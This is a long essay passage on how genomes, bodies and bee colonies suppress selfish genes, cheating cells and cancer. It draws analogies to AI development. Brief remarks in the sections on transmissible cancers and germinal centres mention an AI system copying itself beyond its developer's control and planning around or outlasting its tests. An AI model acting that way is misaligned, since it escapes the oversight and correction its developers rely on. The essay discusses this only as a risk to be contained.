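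This works only if poison and antidote stay together, because a chromosome with the distorters but not the responder would disable its own sperm. Several inversions, stretches of DNA that run back to front compared with the ordinary chromosome, keep them together by preventing the two chromosomes from exchanging pieces in this region. The lack of exchange also makes it harder for selection to remove harmful mutations. Most t haplotypes now carry mutations that kill or sterilise mice with two copies, which keeps the driver from taking over.

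Carriers are also at a disadvantage when females mate with several males, because a carrier's sperm then compete with another male's. In laboratory tests, carriers sired only 11.3 per cent of the offspring when competing with ordinary males. *Polyandry blocks gene drive in a wild house mouse population* uses this figure to model a population that began in 2002 with 12 mice, four of them carriers. If every female had mated with only one male, 66 per cent of newborns should have been carriers, but the average among 3,126 newborns was 11.8 per cent. In the model, the driver dies out if more than 58 per cent of females mate with several males, and the estimate for this population was 60.9 per cent. The margin is thin and the threshold could lie anywhere from 52 to 74 per cent, but the driver had declined steadily since 2002.

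### The parliament of genes

A gene on another chromosome gets into half of a male's sperm whether or not he carries the t haplotype. It gains nothing from the drive, and it is passed on less often if the driver makes the male less fertile. If a mutation in this gene disabled the driver, the male would have more offspring, and half of them would inherit the mutation. Suppressors can therefore spread by ordinary selection.

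The biologist Egbert Leigh built a general argument on this in his 1971 book *Adaptation and Diversity*, comparing the genome to a parliament. A driver benefits only itself and the few genes inherited with it, a group Leigh called a cabal. It harms the rest of the genome, which he called the commonwealth. Leigh expected the commonwealth to win because it has far more genes.

The majority of genes matters, without any debate or vote, because a suppressor can arise by mutation at thousands of places in the genome, while a given kind of driver can arise at only a few. The argument also depends on genes being reshuffled each generation. Genes close to a driver tend to be inherited with it and share its advantage, so selection there favours mutations that strengthen the drive or prevent reshuffling, such as the inversions of the t haplotype.

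A suppressor protects the fertility of the body that will pass it on, so it also avoids a problem that limits policing among strangers, where each member that polices gets back only a small part of the benefit.

### When suppressors spread

Leigh showed that selection could favour a suppressor of one sex-ratio driver. Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, asked whether the argument holds in general. They modelled a large, randomly mating population with a "trait distorter", a gene that gets into more offspring by shifting a trait away from the value that is best for the organism. Examples are a gene on the X chromosome that makes a male have mostly daughters, and a gene on a mobile piece of bacterial DNA that makes its host produce too much of a shared resource.

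A stronger distorter gets into more offspring but also does more harm. The suppressor lies elsewhere in the genome, is active only when the distorter is present, and blocks it completely. Suppression reduces the organism's fitness by the same amount however strong the distorter is.

Without a suppressor, any distorter that satisfies the condition for spreading takes over the whole population. Everyone then has a fitness of 1 − c, where c is the harm that the distorter does. An individual with the suppressor has a fitness of 1 − s instead, where s is the loss from suppression. The suppressor therefore spreads if

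s < c

As the suppressor becomes common, the distorter loses its advantage. An organism with both genes still loses fitness from suppression, so selection now removes the distorter.

With one set of values that Scott and West use for illustration, the results for a weak and a stronger distorter are:

| | Weak distorter | Stronger distorter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of offspring it gets into, when the parent has one copy | 59% | 67% |
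| Loss of fitness from the distorter | 8% | 23% |
| Loss of fitness from suppression | 15% | 15% |
| Result | Takes over and stays | Spreads, then disappears after the suppressor spreads |

The weak distorter persists because suppressing it would lower an organism's fitness more than the distorter does. Once it has spread through the whole population, it has no rival versions left to displace, so every organism is 8 per cent less fit and no gene benefits. Scott and West think that suppression usually lowers fitness by much less than 15 per cent, since cells can destroy a gene's RNA before they make protein from it. If so, only very mild distorters would escape suppression.

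Mild distorters may not stay mild. A mutant that distorts more strongly will replace the original as long as its extra share of offspring outweighs the extra harm. Selection among distorters therefore tends to strengthen them past the point at which suppressing them becomes advantageous. A stronger version would displace any distorter that stayed mild enough to avoid suppression.

Scott and West also dropped the assumption that a suppressor soon appears. New distorters now arise in the cabal, which makes up a fraction θ of the genome, and suppressors arise in the rest. If both kinds of mutation are equally likely at any one place, and suppression is worthwhile, the average distortion over long periods is about

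k × θ / (1 − θ)

where k is the distortion that an unsuppressed distorter causes. Scott and West estimate that the X chromosomes and the genes outside the nucleus make up about 4 per cent of a woman's genome. A cabal of that size would achieve about 4 per cent of the full distortion on average. A higher mutation rate makes no difference, because it speeds up distorters and suppressors equally. If the cabal were half of the genome, the formula would give the full distortion k, and the majority would offer no protection.

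The model supports Leigh for genes that distort traits, but it leaves out many meiotic drivers. One is Segregation Distorter in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, which kills sperm that carry a particular kind of repetitive DNA. Edvalson, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Disruption of small RNAs and mechanistic variation in Segregation Distorter*, report that its exact mechanism is still unclear. Scott and West exclude Segregation Distorter because it benefits from killing rival sperm, not from changing a trait of the fly. The t haplotype would fall outside the model for the same reason.

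### Suppressors that evolved

Drivers on the X chromosome do fit the model and provide much of the evidence. In the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans*, an X-linked gene called *Dox* stops sperm with a Y chromosome from developing, so more than 80 per cent of a male's offspring are daughters. Biologists rarely see this happen, because a gene on chromosome 3, *Nmy*, silences *Dox*.

*Nmy* began as a copy of *Dox* that landed on another chromosome, according to *A sex-ratio Meiotic Drive System in Drosophila simulans. I*. Part of the copy is repeated in reverse, so its RNA folds back on itself into a hairpin. *Distorted Sex Ratios* explains that the cell cuts the hairpin into short pieces that match *Dox* RNA and uses them to find and destroy that RNA, a process called RNA interference. Sperm with a Y chromosome then develop normally.

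A related species, *Drosophila mauritiana*, also has a working *Nmy*, so the driver and its suppressor probably predate the split between the species, roughly 250,000 years ago. The Paris driver, another X-linked driver in *D. simulans*, is much more recent and spread through Africa and the islands of the Indian Ocean within the last 20,000 years, according to *A sex-ratio Meiotic Drive System in Drosophila simulans. II*.

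Scott and West gather further evidence that suppression evolves in response to drive. Wild populations of *D. simulans* with stronger distortion have stronger suppression. Suppression evolved in experiments on two fly species with X-linked drivers, and a suppressor of another sex-ratio distorter spread through a whole population in about five generations. Crosses between fly species sometimes produce lopsided sex ratios because they separate old distorters from the genes that suppressed them.

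Suppression can also come from many genes, each with a small effect. Lyttle (1979), in *Experimental population-genetics of meiotic drive systems .2*, attached Segregation Distorter to the Y chromosome, so that males had almost only sons. In his laboratory populations, many such genes gradually weakened the drive, and new mutations supplied much of the necessary variation. In a later experiment, one population instead accumulated flies with an extra sex chromosome, and XXY mothers produced enough eggs with two X chromosomes to maintain the supply of daughters.

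### When no suppressor arrives in time

The later experiment, described with a computer simulation in *Experimental population-genetics of meiotic drive systems .3* (Lyttle, 1981), also indicates that strong drive can eliminate a population before enough suppressors have appeared. Suppressors accumulate when the drive is weak and the population declines slowly.

*Drosophila pseudoobscura*, a North American fruit fly, has long faced this danger. A driving X chromosome called *SR* kills all of a male's Y-bearing sperm, so he has only daughters. Biologists have found no suppressor of *SR*, and none is firmly established for the t haplotype either. Both drivers are ancient, and Presgraves and colleagues say it is unclear why suppressors evolve readily against some drivers but not others.

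*Polyandry prevents extinction* (2010) tested what limits the spread of *SR*. The researchers let females in some laboratory populations mate with several males and restricted others to one mate each. According to the University of Exeter's *Does promiscuity prevent extinction?*, five of the twelve single-mating populations ran out of males and died out within fifteen generations. The first died out after nine. None of the multiple-mating populations died out. An *SR* male produces only half as many working sperm as a normal male, so his sperm usually compete poorly when a female also mates with another male.

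In the wild, *SR* is also rarer where more females mate with multiple males. Price, Bretman and colleagues tested the offspring of wild females from seven places in the United States for *Does polyandry control population sex ratio via regulation of a selfish gene?* (2014). At one site in Arizona, 52 per cent of females had mated with more than one male, compared with 92 per cent in Montana. *SR* reaches a frequency of 30 per cent near the Mexican border and is nearly absent in the north. The laboratory results make multiple mating a likely cause of this difference, though populations so far apart could differ in many other ways.

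In this case competition between males restrains the driver, and no gene has to silence it. *Ancient gene drives* cites experiments in which females evolved to mate more often because *SR* was present, so a population can also respond to drive through behaviour.

Some drivers have a built-in limit. Meng and Yamashita (2025), in *Intrinsically weak sex chromosome drive through sequential asymmetric meiosis*, studied *Stellate*, an X-linked driver in *D. melanogaster* that another gene normally silences. When they removed this silencing, its harmful protein went mostly into the cells with a Y chromosome at the first division of meiosis. At the second division, the protein usually went into only one of each pair of daughter cells, so about half of the Y-bearing sperm survived. On average, 73 per cent of working sperm carried an X. In their version of a model by W. D. Hamilton, the population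 dies out only if this share exceeds 75 per cent, though the threshold is higher under some other assumptions.

A stronger form of *Stellate* would spread faster within a population, so selection among drivers does not easily explain the limit. The limit may be a by-product of how the protein moves. Populations with stronger drivers may also have died out, leaving no flies to study, in which case selection between populations would have favoured the limit.

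### Mitochondria and the nucleus

Mitochondria descend from a once independent cell and still have some DNA of their own. A cell contains many of them, and a mutation that makes mitochondrial DNA copy itself faster can spread inside the cell even if it reduces the energy supply. The reduced supply harms the body, which makes the genes in the nucleus less likely to be passed on.

In nearly all animals and plants, only one parent, usually the mother, passes on mitochondria. The mitochondria in an embryo are therefore closely related, with few differences for selection to act on. If both parents passed them on, different lineages would meet in every fertilised egg, and a fast-copying mutant could spread from one family line to another. With only one parent passing them on, a harmful mutant stays within one maternal line and declines if that line has fewer offspring.

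Inheriting mitochondria from one parent limits conflict, but that may not be why it evolved. *Selection against Heteroplasmy Explains the Evolution of Uniparental Inheritance of Mitochondria* describes the conflict theory as the leading explanation for more than thirty years, but also discusses others. One is that when each cell has only one kind of mitochondria, cells differ more from one another, so selection can more easily remove those with many harmful mutations. Both theories predict inheritance from one parent, so the fact that it is nearly universal does not favour either.

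The mechanisms that restrict mitochondrial inheritance to the mother vary widely. In some species the father's genes remove mitochondria while sperm are forming, and in others the mother's genes destroy them at or after fertilisation. Radzvilavicius, Lane and Pomiankowski (2017), in *Sexual conflict explains the extraordinary diversity of mechanisms regulating mitochondrial inheritance*, take this variety as a sign that the restriction evolved many times. It sometimes fails, and *Modes and mechanisms for the inheritance of mitochondria and plastids* notes increasingly common reports of animals inheriting their fathers' mitochondria.

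Inheritance from one parent also creates a new conflict. Males do not pass on their mitochondria, so selection does not act against a mitochondrial mutation that harms only males. Most flowering plants produce both pollen and seeds, and only the seeds pass on mitochondria. A mitochondrial mutation that stops a plant from making pollen can spread if the plant makes more seeds as a result. Pollen does pass on nuclear genes, so selection favours nuclear genes that restore pollen production.

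### Enforcement without a centre

Individual contests between drivers and suppressors do end. Presgraves and colleagues explain that a driver may replace all its rivals, or a suppressor may silence it completely. Selection then no longer maintains the driver, so mutations gradually disable it. Genomes contain the remains of many such drivers.

But new drivers keep appearing, and some old ones become active again. *D. simulans* has five *Dox*-like genes on its X chromosome, and two related species have twelve each. Each species also has two suppressor genes, which target different sets of these drivers. A family of drivers in fission yeast has lasted for more than 100 million years, partly by moving to new places in the genome. Cells also use RNA interference against transposons, stretches of DNA that copy themselves around the genome, and Presgraves and colleagues suggest that silencing more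 drivers could leave less capacity for silencing transposons.

No gene directs this defence. RNA interference is a shared mechanism, but each suppressor arises by mutation and spreads because it helps its own carriers. Genomes suppress drivers without any model of the system, so Verdon and his colleague's complaint that regulators' models are crude does not rule out suppression in general.

Genomes instead have a majority of genes that lose when a driver harms the body. They are the majority because nearly all genes depend on the same body to reproduce, and fair meiosis gives each the same chance of being passed on. Even so, a strong driver can destroy a population before the other genes evolve a working suppressor, as it did in the five lost populations of *D. pseudoobscura*.

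## Cells: how bodies keep their cells from competing

An adult human body contains roughly 30 trillion cells, all descended from one fertilised egg. They start with the same genes, but copying errors during division soon create genetic differences that selection can act on. Some of the body's defences against competition among cells work between generations, and others work within a single lifetime.

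### Starting again from one cell

Most animals and plants grow from a single cell. Without this bottleneck, a cheating cell could pass from parent to offspring together with the cells it exploits.

Suppose that one in ten of a parent's reproductive cells carries a cheating mutation. If each offspring grows from one cell, nine offspring in ten contain no cheats and the tenth consists entirely of cheats, with no cooperators to exploit. All the variation lies between bodies. If each offspring grows from ten cells picked at random, about 65 per cent of offspring contain at least one cheat, and nine tenths of the variation lies inside bodies, where cheats can exploit cooperators. Relatedness among the founding cells falls from 1 to 0.1.

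The social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* has no such bottleneck. These amoebae live alone in the soil and eat bacteria. When food runs out, about 10,000 of them crawl together into a slug, which later becomes a fruiting body. About a fifth of the cells die to form its stalk, and the others become spores at the top, where they can disperse more easily. Some amoebae cheat by getting more than their share of cells into the spores.

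In an experiment published in 2011, Jennie Kuzdzal-Fick and her colleagues tested how far cheating could spread among amoebae by growing 24 lines from one ancestral clone. In each round they put a million spores on a plate, let the amoebae feed and form fruiting bodies, and mixed the new spores thoroughly before starting the next round. A new mutant therefore nearly always had neighbours without its mutation. According to *Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG* (Walker, Sherpa and colleagues, 2023), 19 of the 24 lines had evolved to cheat their ancestor after 31 rounds, or about 290 generations. On average, 31 per cent of the clones in a line could no longer form a fruiting body on their own, and in one line 69 per cent could not. Mixtures with more of these clones produced fewer spores.

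In the wild, by contrast, biologists have found no amoeba clones that depend on cheating among more than 2,000 collected (Washington University in St. Louis, *Close family ties keep cheaters in check, study finds*, 2011). *Multicellularity in animals* (Howe, Rink and colleagues, 2022) puts the average relatedness of wild amoebae that gather together at 0.98. A mutant that cannot build a stalk therefore usually gathers with its own kind and produces no spores.

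The researchers also measured how often such mutants arise. They kept 90 lines in which they repeatedly picked one amoeba at random to found the next colony, so selection had almost no effect. After almost a thousand generations, every line could still form fruiting bodies. At a mutation rate above about one in 30,000 per generation, at least one line would very probably have lost this ability. From this limit they calculated that a colony founded by one cell could divide for 100 generations or more before cheats became a problem. A blue whale has perhaps 10¹⁷ cells, which a single cell can produce in only about 57 doublings. However, the calculation does not cover tumours, and whales keep replacing cells throughout their lives.

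An amoeba strain can outcompete others without cheating. In *Cheating does not explain selective differences at high and low relatedness*, Saxer, Brock and colleagues (2010) mixed eight wild strains. One strain prevailed in all twelve populations at high relatedness and three predominated in all twelve at low relatedness, but cheating did not account for the difference. *Lack of Ecological and Life History Context Can Create the Illusion* argues that a strain may seem to exploit others only because biologists have measured its success at one stage of life. Walker and colleagues checked this possibility for the mutants that had lost their fruiting bodies by letting amoebae evolve without ever reaching the multicellular stage. Such mutants hardly increased, so their advantage in the original experiment arose during the multicellular stage, most likely from cheating.

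A bottleneck offers less protection if bodies merge after passing through it. In *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters*, Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen (2016) evolved sixteen lines of the mould *Neurospora crassa*, whose colonies can fuse and exchange nuclei. Eight of the lines carried a mutation that prevented fusion. All sixteen grew from single-celled spores at each of 31 transfers. Spore yield fell in all eight lines that could fuse, to a third of the ancestor's on average, but stayed close to the ancestor's in the lines that could not.

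The cheats in these lines grew badly alone but did well when they fused with cooperative strains, mainly because they reduced their partners' output. After ten more transfers they had taken over one line completely, while cooperative strains survived in the other seven. The three cheats tested against a strain they could not fuse with had no significant advantage. But they did better than their poor growth alone would predict, perhaps because they fed on the contents of dying cells.

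Yeast can acquire a bottleneck almost by accident. In *Experimental evolution of multicellularity*, Ratcliff, Denison and colleagues (2012) grew ten populations of single-celled baker's yeast and each day transferred only the cells that sank fastest. Within 60 transfers, snowflakes dominated all ten populations. These are branching clusters in which daughter cells stay attached to their mothers. Snowflakes had a 34 per cent fitness advantage under selection for sinking, but appeared to be about 10 per cent less fit without it. Even so, no single-celled strain took over in three snowflake populations during 35 transfers without this selection.

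Ratcliff, Fankhauser and colleagues (2015), in *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast*, showed that disabling a single gene, *ACE2*, is enough to produce snowflake-shaped clusters of yeast. When a branch breaks off, all its cells descend from the one at its base, so the new cluster has passed through a bottleneck even though it starts with many cells. The researchers modelled a 16-cell cluster in which half the cells carry a mutation. If clusters shed random clumps of cells, only 0.6 per cent of the offspring would contain only mutants. Snowflakes separate the two types completely, so they need no policing to keep cheats from accumulating.

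Selection then acts on whole clusters. In the first experiment, later snowflakes had more cells that killed themselves, and the dead cells seemed to be weak points where small offspring could break off. *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* compared 20 populations of snowflakes with 20 of a yeast whose separate cells clump together. After 24 weeks of selection for both growth and sinking, the snowflakes had improved mainly as groups and the clumping yeast mainly as individual cells.

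In the longest of these experiments, snowflakes that could not use oxygen became about 20,000 times larger within 600 days. *Genome duplication in a long-term multicellularity evolution experiment* (Tong, Datta and colleagues, 2025) followed the experiment to 1,000 days, or about 5,000 generations. It reports that ten populations doubled their genomes early on and kept them doubled, because larger cells make larger clusters. Bozdag, who started the experiment in 2018, says it has since passed 1,500 days and 7,500 generations. He puts the average size of the large clusters at 300,000 cells, compared with a few hundred in earlier work. However, the researchers have selected for large clusters every day throughout the experiment. It therefore shows how readily wholes can evolve under steady selection for wholes, but not how often such selection occurs in nature.

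### Setting the germline aside

Even with a bottleneck, cells can compete to found the next body. A cell could cheat, and gain, by avoiding the body's work and producing eggs or sperm instead. Many animals limit this opportunity by setting aside, early in development, a germline of cells that will produce the eggs or sperm.

In the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, the germline is separate after four cell divisions, and in humans after several weeks. Howe and colleagues describe experiments in which biologists removed the germline's precursor cells from sea urchin and roundworm embryos. The animals developed normally, but their gonads contained no eggs or sperm.

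The sea squirt *Botryllus* lacks this protection. Its colonies can fuse, and the cells of some strains then occur only in the gonads and among the stem cells in the blood. These strains reproduce through a body that other strains build.

Yet many animals do not set aside a germline early. Sponges, *Hydra* and flatworms keep cells throughout life that can become either body tissue or eggs and sperm. Some laboratory strains of flatworm have reproduced only by splitting in two for decades, without a single-cell bottleneck, and they seem to function as well as sexual strains. Howe and colleagues conclude that the potential for selection inside animals is common but open conflict appears rare, though few biologists have looked for it in these species.

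Setting the germline aside also does not stop selection within it. Some mutations make the stem cells that produce sperm multiply faster, so older fathers pass these mutations on more often than the mutation rate alone would explain. The same mutations cause developmental disorders in children. Because of the single-cell bottleneck, every cell of the child carries the mutation, so selection between people can act against it.

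*Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity* (Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues, 2014) tested whether a germline could begin as a population of cheats, using the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. In a still tube of broth, mutants that produce a glue form a mat at the surface, where they get more oxygen. The cheats are mutants that stop making the glue but still benefit from the mat, and they spread until it collapses.

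The researchers used these cheats as the mat's offspring. They grew each mat from one glue-making cell, and after six days they transferred only the cheats to a fresh tube. Three days later they started the next mat from a glue-maker that had arisen among the cheats by mutation. A line died out if its mat collapsed early, if it produced no cheats, or if the cheats produced no glue-makers.

In a first trial, all 120 lines died out by the sixth cycle. The researchers then divided 120 lines into 15 populations of eight and replaced each line that failed with a copy of a surviving one, normally from the same population. This added selection between lines. After ten cycles, the lines left more offspring mats than their ancestors had, although each mat contained fewer cells. One lineage had evolved a genetic switch that turned glue production off and on. The switch was a run of seven identical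 DNA letters that easily gained or lost a letter. This lineage took over all eight places in its population.

In a parallel experiment, the researchers discarded the cheats and started every mat from glue-makers. These lines also improved, but only because their cells competed better. Selection had less opportunity to produce a new kind of whole when the cheats were discarded than when they were put to use.

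Hammerschmidt and colleagues said that the fitness of the lines had separated from the fitness of their cells. Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues, who include three of the original researchers, criticised this description in *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality* (2022). They argue that once collectives are stable in size, their fitness and that of their cells must agree when measured over equivalent periods. The cells lost short-term growth, but their descendants persisted because the lines did.

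*Experimental evolution of evolvability* (Barnett, Meister and Rainey, 2025) describes a later experiment from the same laboratory, which also selected among lineages that had to keep switching between two states. Some lineages evolved a stretch of DNA that mutated up to 10,000 times faster than in the original lineage, according to the Max Planck Society's *Adaptation with foresight*. Selection among wholes can therefore change how their parts vary, as well as which parts survive.

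### Limits on division and survival

Neither the bottleneck nor the germline prevents a fast-dividing mutant cell from overrunning its body. But most animal cells divide only when they receive growth signals from other cells, and tissues confine long-term division to a few stem cells. In the gut, stem cells sit at the bottom of small pits. Their descendants move upwards, and the gut sheds most of them within a week, so a mutation that arises in a descendant usually disappears with it.

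Many human cells also have a built-in limit on how often they can divide. In 1961 Leonard Hayflick and Paul Moorhead reported that human connective-tissue cells stop dividing after about 50 doublings in culture. Telomeres, the protective ends of chromosomes, get shorter at each division, and a cell stops dividing when its telomeres become too short. If no cells died, fifty doublings could turn one cell into about 10¹⁵, more than thirty times the number in a human body, so this limit alone would not stop a tumour. But tumours lose many cells as they grow, and most cancers switch on telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds telomeres. Mice keep telomerase active in many tissues, while large rodents such as beavers and capybaras mostly switch it off. The limit may therefore matter more in larger bodies, which have more cells that could become cancerous.

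A cell with damaged DNA can also kill itself through programmed cell death, or apoptosis. Otherwise, it could survive and pass its mutations to its descendants. Cells also kill themselves if they stop receiving survival signals from their surroundings, which makes it hard for them to grow in the wrong part of the body.

Tumour-suppressor genes control many of these responses. The best known, *TP53*, makes a protein called p53 that can stop a damaged cell from dividing or trigger its death. A cell that loses p53 can keep dividing despite damage that would stop or kill its neighbours. About half of human cancers have mutations in *TP53*, and most people who inherit a faulty copy develop cancer, often when young.

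A second copy of a gene acts as a backup. In 1971 Alfred Knudson used this to explain retinoblastoma, an eye cancer of young children. Suppose a developing retina has ten million cells and each copy of a tumour-suppressor gene fails in one cell in a million. Both copies fail in one cell in a trillion, so only about one retina in 100,000 contains such a cell. If a child inherits one faulty copy, about ten cells in each retina will lose the other. These round numbers are illustrative, but children who inherit a faulty copy do often get several tumours, while other children rarely get any.

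Backups are less effective when selection acts between one failure and the next. If the first mutation helps a cell multiply into a clone of a million, any of those million cells can acquire the second. Cancers usually develop through several such steps, so multiplying the probabilities of each mutation in a single cell makes cancer look far rarer than it is.

The immune system is the main remaining defence against cells that escape their own controls. Cells display fragments of their proteins on their surface, and immune cells called T cells can kill cells that display unfamiliar fragments. People who take drugs to suppress their immune system after an organ transplant get cancer about twice as often as the general population, though viruses cause some of the extra cancers.

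Surveillance also selects for cells that escape it. Tumours often stop displaying the fragments that T cells recognise, but natural killer cells, another type of immune cell, attack cells that display too few. Howe and colleagues compare this monitoring to how honeybee workers remove one another's eggs.

### Cancer across species

Worldwide, about one person in five develops cancer. Cancer cells are cheats, but Howe and colleagues distinguish them from cheats that can pass from group to group. A tumour's adaptations normally die with the patient, and the next tumour has to evolve its own. Defences against cancer, however, pass through the germline and can improve over millions of years.

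Larger and longer-lived animals need stronger defences against cancer. A person has well over a thousand times as many cells as a mouse and lives about thirty times as long. If each human cell were as likely as a mouse cell to become cancerous in a given year, cancer would kill people very early in life. The epidemiologist Richard Peto drew attention to this puzzle, now called Peto's paradox, in the 1970s. Within a species, larger individuals do get more cancer. In people, the risk rises by roughly 10 per cent for each additional ten centimetres of height.

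Recent comparisons differ on how far the paradox holds. In 2022 Orsolya Vincze and colleagues analysed records of 110,148 zoo mammals from 191 species and found that the risk of dying of cancer was largely independent of a species' size and lifespan. In 2025 Zachary Compton and colleagues found somewhat more tumours in larger species, based on 16,049 post-mortem examinations of animals from 292 species, including birds, reptiles and amphibians. George Butler and colleagues also found more cancer in larger species that year, in a study of 263 species. The increase is still far smaller than we would expect from the difference in cell numbers, so large animals must have evolved better protection per cell.

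Compton and colleagues found tumours, including benign ones, in 63 per cent of ferrets but in fewer than 2 per cent of common porpoises. Zoo animals may live longer than wild ones and eat differently, and some species have few records. Even so, the range suggests that species differ greatly in how strongly they suppress tumours.

Elephants are the best-known example of strong cancer suppression. Lisa Abegglen and colleagues estimated in 2015 that about 5 per cent of elephants die of cancer, compared with 11 to 25 per cent of people. African elephants have about 20 copies of *TP53* where humans have one, though most of the extra copies are incomplete and biologists are still working out what they do. When the researchers exposed white blood cells to radiation, about 15 per cent of the elephant cells self-destructed, compared with 7 per cent of the human cells. This fits the idea that elephants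 destroy damaged cells more readily, but it does not prove that the extra genes explain their low cancer rate. Bowhead whales can live for more than 200 years without extra copies of *TP53*, and their cells repair broken DNA unusually well.

No species has eliminated cancer, and there is little reason to expect natural selection to eliminate it. Stronger defences can have drawbacks, since a body that kills damaged cells too readily may run short of cells to repair its tissues. Protection in old age also adds little to the number of offspring an animal leaves, particularly if most animals die earlier of something else. Selection therefore favours defences that usually last through the reproductive years. Each offspring then starts from one cell, without the mutant clones that built up in its parents' bodies.

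### Mutant clones in healthy tissue

Selection among cells is common even in people without cancer. In 2015 Iñigo Martincorena and colleagues sequenced small samples of normal eyelid skin from four people aged 55 to 73. Between 18 and 32 per cent of the cells carried mutations that had helped them spread, mostly in genes that also contribute to cancer.

Three years later the same group examined the lining of the oesophagus in nine people. In the middle-aged and older donors, cells with mutations in a gene called *NOTCH1* made up 12 to 80 per cent of the tissue, which still looked normal and did its job. *NOTCH1* mutations were several times rarer in cancers of the oesophagus than in the healthy lining, so many of these clones may be harmless or even protective. In 2021, Bartomeu Colom and colleagues found that mutant clones in the mouse oesophagus could outcompete and remove very small tumours.

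Bodies therefore only partly stop selection among their cells. They limit how far most winning cells can spread and what those cells can do to the organ, and the competition ends when the body dies. A body that lived for thousands of years without returning to a single cell would need much stronger defences than any animal is known to have.

### Cancers that outlive their hosts

A few cancers have escaped this limit by spreading from one animal to another. In one dog cancer, living tumour cells pass between animals during mating and grow in the new host. Adrian Baez-Ortega and colleagues compared 546 of these tumours in 2019 and estimated that they all descend from one dog that lived 4,000 to 8,500 years ago. The cancer has since spread around the world.

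Tasmanian devils pass on cancer cells when they bite one another's faces. Biologists first noticed the disease in 1996 and found a second, separately evolved transmissible cancer in 2014. The first cancer has greatly reduced the wild population. Its cells avoid immune attack partly by displaying very few of the surface molecules that would mark them as foreign. Clams and other shellfish also have transmissible cancers, which spread through seawater.

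Howe and colleagues note that selection can refine transmissible cancers over many hosts, which it cannot do for an ordinary tumour. Such cancers are rare, partly because immune systems usually reject cells from other animals. They still show how much the normal suppression of cheating cells depends on those cells being unable to leave the body. A misbehaving AI system that could copy itself to computers outside its developer's control would be more like a transmissible cancer than an ordinary tumour, because shutting down the developer's own machines would not remove it.

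### Selection that the body uses

In one kind of tissue, the body speeds up selection among its own cells. Immune cells called B cells make antibodies, proteins that bind to viruses and other invaders. A new virus may match the antibodies of only a few B cells, and those antibodies often bind it poorly. During an infection, these B cells gather in germinal centres, temporary structures in the lymph nodes and other immune tissue, where they compete to bind the virus more tightly.

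Germinal centres meet all three Darwinian conditions. At each division, an enzyme introduces about one mutation per thousand DNA letters into the antibody genes, roughly a million times the normal rate. Daughter cells inherit the changes. B cells then pick up fragments of the virus from other cells that hold it in place, and those that bind best collect the most. They show these fragments to helper T cells, which signal the most successful B cells to survive and divide again. The others self-destruct, and up to half of the B cells in a germinal centre may die every six hours. Over a few weeks, the antibodies often come to bind ten to a hundred times more tightly.

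The body limits this competition. It confines the fastest mutation largely to the antibody genes, and the competing B cells cannot survive for long without signals from other cells. The competition usually winds down after the infection. Some winners remain as memory cells or produce antibodies for years, but none enters the germline, so children do not inherit the improved antibody genes.

The accelerationists' argument about variance does not account for this possibility. A body suppresses competition among most of its cells, yet it can adapt to a new virus within weeks by allowing competition where it is useful. A company could likewise generate many variants of an AI system, test them, copy the best and delete the rest, without letting the variants compete freely for computers or customers. The comparison holds only if the variants cannot influence the test or keep themselves running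 after they fail it. Unlike B cells, a capable AI system might be able to plan around its test.

Even B cells sometimes escape the body's control. Germinal centres turn down some of the defences that p53 provides so that B cells can survive so much DNA damage. The enzyme that mutates their antibody genes occasionally mutates other genes too, including ones that control division and survival. A cell may then keep dividing whether or not its antibody binds anything. Most human B-cell lymphomas begin in germinal centres or in cells that have passed through them.

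## Insect colonies: how workers stop one another from reproducing

Honeybee workers, unlike the cells of a body, do not start out as clones. The queen mates with ten to twenty males, so most of her workers are only half-sisters. Each worker has ovaries that can produce eggs, yet only about one adult male in a thousand is a worker's son. Hardly any workers lay eggs while the colony has a queen, and other workers eat nearly all the eggs of those that do.

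### Whose sons a worker gains from raising

In bees, ants and wasps, a fertilised egg normally becomes a female, with one set of chromosomes from each parent. An unfertilised egg becomes a male, with only one set, from his mother. Biologists call this system haplodiploidy. A honeybee worker cannot mate, but she can have sons by laying unfertilised eggs.

A worker's son inherits any given gene of hers with probability one half. A son of the queen has that gene with probability one quarter, because the worker had a one-half chance of getting it from the queen, and the queen had a one-half chance of also giving it to him.

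A worker's relatedness to another worker's son depends on whether the two workers have the same father. A male has only one set of chromosomes, so all his sperm are genetically identical. Workers with the same father therefore share all the genes they got from him and, on average, half of those they got from the queen, which makes their relatedness three quarters. Workers with different fathers have a relatedness of one quarter. Each worker passes half of her genes to a son, so a worker's relatedness is three eighths to a full sister's son and one eighth to a half-sister's son.

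If the queen mates with k males who father equal numbers of workers, about 1/k of a worker's nestmates are full sisters. Her average relatedness to other workers' sons is then

(1/k) × 3/8 + (1 − 1/k) × 1/8 = 1/8 + 1/(4k)

| A worker's relatedness to | One mating | Two matings | Ten matings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own sons | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The queen's sons | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Other workers' sons, on average | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
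| Other workers, on average | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

A worker is always most closely related to her own sons, so selection favours laying her own eggs. But if the queen has mated more than twice, the worker is more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons. Selection can then favour workers that eat one another's eggs and raise the queen's sons instead. Thousands of nestmates gain from stopping any worker that lays, much as the rest of the genome gains from suppressing a meiotic driver.

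Starr raised this idea in 1984, and the biologist Francis Ratnieks turned it into a genetic model in 1988. Ratnieks, Monnin and Foster (2001) point out in *Inclusive fitness theory* that the prediction came before anyone had detected the behaviour. In Frank's model, policing also spreads most easily at low relatedness, but because unchecked competition has ruined the group. A honeybee worker can gain from policing even in a thriving colony, because policing replaces distant relatives with closer ones.

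### How fast the eggs disappear

In 1989 Ratnieks and Visscher tested the prediction in honeybee colonies with a queen. The workers discriminated strongly against male eggs laid by other workers, and fewer than one in a hundred of these eggs survived. After the eggs hatched, the workers no longer treated the larvae differently, so policing has to happen in the three days before hatching.

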